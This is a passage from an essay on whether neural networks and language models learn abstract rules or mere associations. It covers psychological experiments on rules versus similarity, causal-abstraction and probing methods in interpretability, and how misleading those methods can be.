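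The best reply is that a network must learn its detectors from its training data. It will normally develop a detector for *k* in first and third place only if the data contains strings of that kind. Researchers who control the data can leave out most of these strings, as Li and Webb in effect did by using 10,000 tokens. The associative explanation must then include some way to handle the missing strings, such as resemblance between embeddings, which is also a specific mechanism that researchers can test.

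This kind of control is not possible with large language models, which learn from trillions of tokens that may include a supposedly new word or puzzle. Searching the training text for exact strings can miss close variants. A model cannot have memorized random strings made up for one experiment, but it may still have seen the same pattern thousands of times with other words.

Researchers can avoid the problem by training small networks from scratch, which lets them control the training data, but the results may not apply to large models. Griffiths and colleagues note that some researchers think pretrained networks have such different learning biases that results from networks without pretraining may not carry over to them.

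### Can experiments separate rules from similarity?

Psychologists had met the same difficulty in studying people. Hahn and Chater first answer the objection that any rule can be redescribed as similarity, by counting items as similar when the rule gives them the same output. They reply that real similarity depends on shared properties, comes in degrees and is greatest between identical items. The redescription uses only one property, the rule's output, so items are either similar or not, and two very different items can be as similar as two identical ones. Rules and similarity are therefore distinct ideas, but experiments may not be able to tell them apart.

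According to Hahn and Chater, experiments can often decide between one fully specified rule and one fully specified measure of similarity. Deciding between all rule-based theories and all similarity-based theories is much harder, because almost all of a theory's predictions depend on which rules or similarities it assumes. Infinitely many rules fit any finite set of examples, and similarity depends on which properties count and how much weight each receives.

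The zero-shot vocabulary test has a human counterpart. People memorize strings of letters that follow a hidden grammar, then judge strings made of different letters. They usually do slightly better than chance. They might have learned rules, but they might also have stored each string as a pattern, such as "the first letter returns at the end", or compared each new string with an old one by analogy. Computer models that use analogy did as well as people or better. So in people too, success with new letters is weak evidence for a rule.

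Extrapolation is stronger evidence against similarity. In one kind of experiment, people learn to press a button for longer when an object is larger. Suppose the objects have sizes 1 to 5 and the correct times are 1 to 5 seconds. For an object of size 8, copying the response to the most similar known object gives 5 seconds, but people press for longer than that. Hahn and Chater accept this as strong evidence against similarity to stored cases. But a network with a single weighted link would also extrapolate, so the result is not evidence for a rule.

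A network of this kind is neither rule-based nor similarity-based by these definitions. It stores no past cases, and it does not match its weights against the input. Similar inputs lead to similar outputs, just as similar rocks make similar splashes, but nothing computes the similarity. Evidence that a network does not store cases therefore cannot determine whether it has an abstract rule or only learned links from inputs to outputs.

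Hahn and Chater conclude that no single experiment is decisive but that several kinds of evidence together may be persuasive. They suggest looking at errors of memory. Suppose someone has learned that an object belongs to a category if it is not red or is a triangle. If they later remember the rule as "red or not a triangle", they will misclassify every red circle, red square and blue triangle. Someone who misremembers one stored case should make errors mainly on objects that resemble it. In 1998 Hahn and Chater knew of no study that had used this contrast.

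Researchers can now produce such errors deliberately in networks. When Li and Webb swapped the representation of one rule for that of another, some networks gave the other rule's answer for nearly every combination of tokens. We would expect a single change to have such widespread effects if the combinations shared a rule, but not if each had its own link.

### Is association the simpler explanation?

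When both explanations fit the results, a skeptic may prefer the associative one because it seems to assume less. Researchers have had a similar dispute about animals for decades. Maes, De Filippo and colleagues (2015), in *Feature- versus rule-based generalization in rats, pigeons and humans*, argue that much of the evidence for abstract learning in animals is inconclusive because nobody has convincingly ruled out associative explanations. For example, rats, pigeons and baboons have learned to tell displays of identical items from displays of different ones, but they could do this by responding to how varied the display is. In other experiments, pigeons saw a target before the items they had to choose from, so they may have chosen whichever item they had seen recently.

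The animal dispute also shows how an associative theory can be extended to fit new results and still make a risky prediction. Suppose a learner finds that A and B each predict an outcome when they appear alone, but not when they appear together. If A and B each have a strength of 1 and strengths add up, the pair should predict the outcome more strongly than either does alone. Associative theorists solve this by treating the combination as an additional cue with a strength of −2, which brings the total to zero.

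The psychologists Shanks and Darby used the limits of this solution to design a test for people. Some pairs behaved like A and B, while others did the reverse, so C and D predicted nothing alone but predicted the outcome together. Both cases follow one rule, that a pair has the opposite outcome to its members. People also learned that I and J each predicted the outcome, but never saw them together. They learned that K and L together did not predict it, but never saw either alone. Since nobody could have learned a cue for the combination of I and J, the associative theory has to predict its outcome from I and J separately.

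| Test item | Opposites rule | Association |
|---|---|---|
| I and J together | No outcome | Outcome |
| K or L alone | Outcome | No outcome |

People who had learned the training items well tended to follow the rule, while those who had learned them less well followed the association. According to Maes and colleagues, nearly everyone on both sides agrees that simple associative theories cannot explain why the first group followed the rule. The test needs both kinds of pair because, if every pair in training had predicted nothing, a learner might expect nothing from a new pair simply because it resembled the earlier ones.

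It is also unclear that association is the simpler explanation. It needs fewer kinds of operation but can need far more links. In the ABA and ABB task, a table of all possible examples grows roughly with the square of the vocabulary size, while the instruction to compare the third token with the first stays the same length. The rule may therefore be easier for a small network to learn, as Li and Webb suggest for theirs, whereas linking letters to classes was easier for T5. Simplicity depends on the network and its training data, so there is no good general reason to start with a strong preference for association.

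### Can any network match any algorithm?

Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues expected that researchers would probably need to look inside a network if its inputs and outputs could not show whether it uses associations or rules. But internal explanations are not unique either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found several circuits that reproduced the same behavior and several interpretations of a single circuit. It also found that several algorithms matched the same network under intervention, and that a single algorithm matched different parts of the network.

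*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* gives an example based on the pairs-of-pairs task. The natural algorithm determines whether the first pair matches, whether the second pair matches, and whether these two results agree. One circuit determines whether the first pair matches but computes the final answer directly from all four items, with no separate step for the second pair. A researcher can reconstruct the missing step, because the second pair matches exactly when the result for the first pair equals the final answer. Under this translation, this circuit also implements the natural algorithm. However, changing the result for the first pair without changing the result for the second requires rewiring the circuit, not just changing a value. The paper leaves open whether such a circuit should count as implementing the algorithm.

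Researchers often test whether a network uses an algorithm by fitting a map between the network's internal vectors and the algorithm's variables. They then transfer one variable's value from one run to another and check whether the answer changes as the algorithm requires. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a much more general result about this test. If the map can be any reversible function, every network that solves a task passes the test perfectly for every algorithm that solves the task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different internal vectors, that each layer can lead to every possible output, and that the network is large enough for the algorithm's steps.

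The proof works because the map can do the computation itself. If every input has its own internal vector, a flexible enough map can identify the input and look up the value of any variable, even one the network never computes. It can then select an internal vector that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires. A perfect match therefore need not be evidence of how the network reaches its answers.

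Sutter and colleagues also showed that researchers can find such maps in practice. In one task, a sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. With flexible maps, the algorithm perfectly matched untrained language models with random weights. It also matched two small trained models that could not do the task. In a model with 410 million parameters, which began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, the most flexible map gave a nearly perfect match from the start of training. A linear map came close to a perfect match only once training was complete.

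One good reply is that a useful map should work for inputs that were not used to fit it. When Sutter and colleagues fitted a map with one set of names and tested it with another, it failed. This tests the interpretation, rather than the network, on words not used to fit it. Sutter and colleagues agree that such generalization should have a central role. Their theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data.

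The other reply is to restrict the maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* defines implementation relative to a class of allowed maps. In the network trained on pairs of pairs, a rotation of the internal vectors was enough to find the natural algorithm. Restricting the maps avoids the theorem, but researchers then need a reason to believe that the allowed maps can capture how networks represent information. The paper connects the choice of maps to how well an explanation generalizes and predicts.

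An algorithm that fits a network less exactly may even be better for prediction. Suppose a network judges sameness correctly except for one pair of different items, which it labels "same". An algorithm with an exception for that pair matches the network perfectly. The paper suggests that it may still be better to attribute the ordinary rule to the network and treat the mislabeled pair as an error, since simpler algorithms may predict more.

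### Linear maps can also mislead

Allowing only linear maps is not a complete safeguard. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that a linear map can connect two unrelated directions in a network, one that distinguishes the inputs and one that changes the output.

For example, let a model represent the subject's gender by a number g, which is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman". A separate number v determines the verb. It is −1 for both subjects, and the model uses a plural verb only if v is positive. Gender has no influence on the verb. Now a researcher defines a new variable

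s = 1.5g + v

For "the man", s is −2.5, and for "the woman" it is 0.5. The researcher transfers the value 0.5 to the run with "the man" and leaves g at −1. The model's own number v then becomes

v = s − 1.5g = 0.5 + 1.5 = 2

The researcher's definition of s supplied the connection between women and plural verbs, but when the verb becomes plural, the model appears to have a rule that women take plural verbs.

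Sutter and colleagues fitted maps for this absurd rule to a real language model, Pythia-1B, and the resulting interventions strongly affected the choice of verb. They found a more worrying case in Llama 3.1 8B, because a researcher might well expect the model to use the rule they tested. In 27 + 64 = 91, the units carry 1 to the tens, so removing the carry should change the answer to 81. A linear map produced such changes, but the two dimensions it had found did not seem to matter for ordinary addition, since removing them lowered accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. Other parts of a model can sometimes compensate for a removed one, so this result alone would not be conclusive.

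They therefore moved the model's internal vectors to many points in those two dimensions and recorded the answers. For a real feature, such as subject-verb agreement in number, each group of sentences already lay in the region that produced the verb form matching its subject. In the spurious cases, both groups lay where the intervention changed nothing, and the direction that separated them was perpendicular to the one that changed the output.

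Some of the evidence for roles is less exposed to this problem. Li and Webb used the difference between two averages instead of fitting a map to produce the desired answers. In the example with g and v, the averages for "the man" and "the woman" differ in g but not in v, so adding the difference would leave the verb singular. In their experiment with names and attributes, the averages also worked for new names. Such checks exclude the easiest ways to impose an interpretation, though they do not prove that only one is possible.

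### When probes and performance disagree

Many claims about grammar inside language models depend on probes, small models trained to read information from a network's internal vectors. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested whether models whose vectors reveal more syntax are also better at grammar. They used three syntax probes on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. One probe looked for a matrix B that turned distances between the words' vectors h into numbers of grammatical links d:

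‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ dᵢⱼ

In "The dogs near the tree bark", *dogs* is one link from *bark*, and *tree* is two links away. The probe's score is the share of links it recovers.

Agarwal and colleagues compared these scores with the models' accuracy on BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. None of the three probes significantly predicted overall accuracy, and the best explained only about 5 percent of the differences in accuracy between models. Two predicted accuracy on words such as "himself", which must agree with an earlier noun. But a control probe, trained to recover similarities in word meaning, could also correlate strongly with performance on a grammar task. In some of the hardest tests, Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the probe had found the link that mattered, such as the one between subject and verb, and whether the model had chosen the right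 sentence. The two results matched only 40 to 60 percent of the time.

These results undermine the inference from a successful probe to a rule that the model uses, and the control probe shows that even a correlation with performance can be misleading. The models may still use syntactic information, either in a form that a linear probe misses or in a different layer. Their overall scores may also have been too similar for a clear relationship to appear.

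### Symbols as a description of the problem

Griffiths and colleagues use David Marr's three levels of explanation to keep both symbols and networks. The computational level describes the problem a system solves and the ideal solution, the algorithmic level describes the steps and representations it uses, and the implementation level describes their physical form. For example, one can explain bird flight by the laws of aerodynamics or by how feathers, muscles and bones work. They propose that logic and grammar describe the problems that minds and language models solve, while neural networks describe the processes that approximate the solutions.

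Under this proposal, networks often behave as if they followed rules because much of their training data comes from symbolic systems, such as computer code, mathematics and, according to Griffiths and colleagues, natural language. The proposal also leads us to expect imperfect rule-following. For example, both people and language models tend to let general knowledge interfere with their judgments of logical validity.

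A computational-level description does not tell us which mechanism a particular network uses. The network that compares letters and the one with 30 detectors solve the same repetition problem, so they have the same computational-level description. The disagreement about rules and associations concerns the algorithmic level. Griffiths and colleagues accept that networks might implement traditional symbolic systems, might be so different that psychologists should abandon symbols, or might fall somewhere in between. They add that deciding when one system implements another will take philosophical as well as technical work, and the arguments about flexible maps show why.

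The same distinction applies to mathematics. In 2026, AI systems proved statements that had been open for decades. They cannot have looked up a stored proof, because none existed, but this does not tell us how they found the steps. A proof checker, itself a symbolic program, can make up for an unreliable process. A model that makes an error in 1 percent of its steps would complete a 1,000-step proof without corrections about once in 23,000 attempts. If a checker identified each faulty step and the model tried again, it would need only about ten corrections. Some language models also learn to reason with feedback from symbolic verifiers during training. A correct proof could therefore come from a model that applies abstract rules throughout, or from one that suggests steps by learned association and relies on a checker to reject the bad ones.
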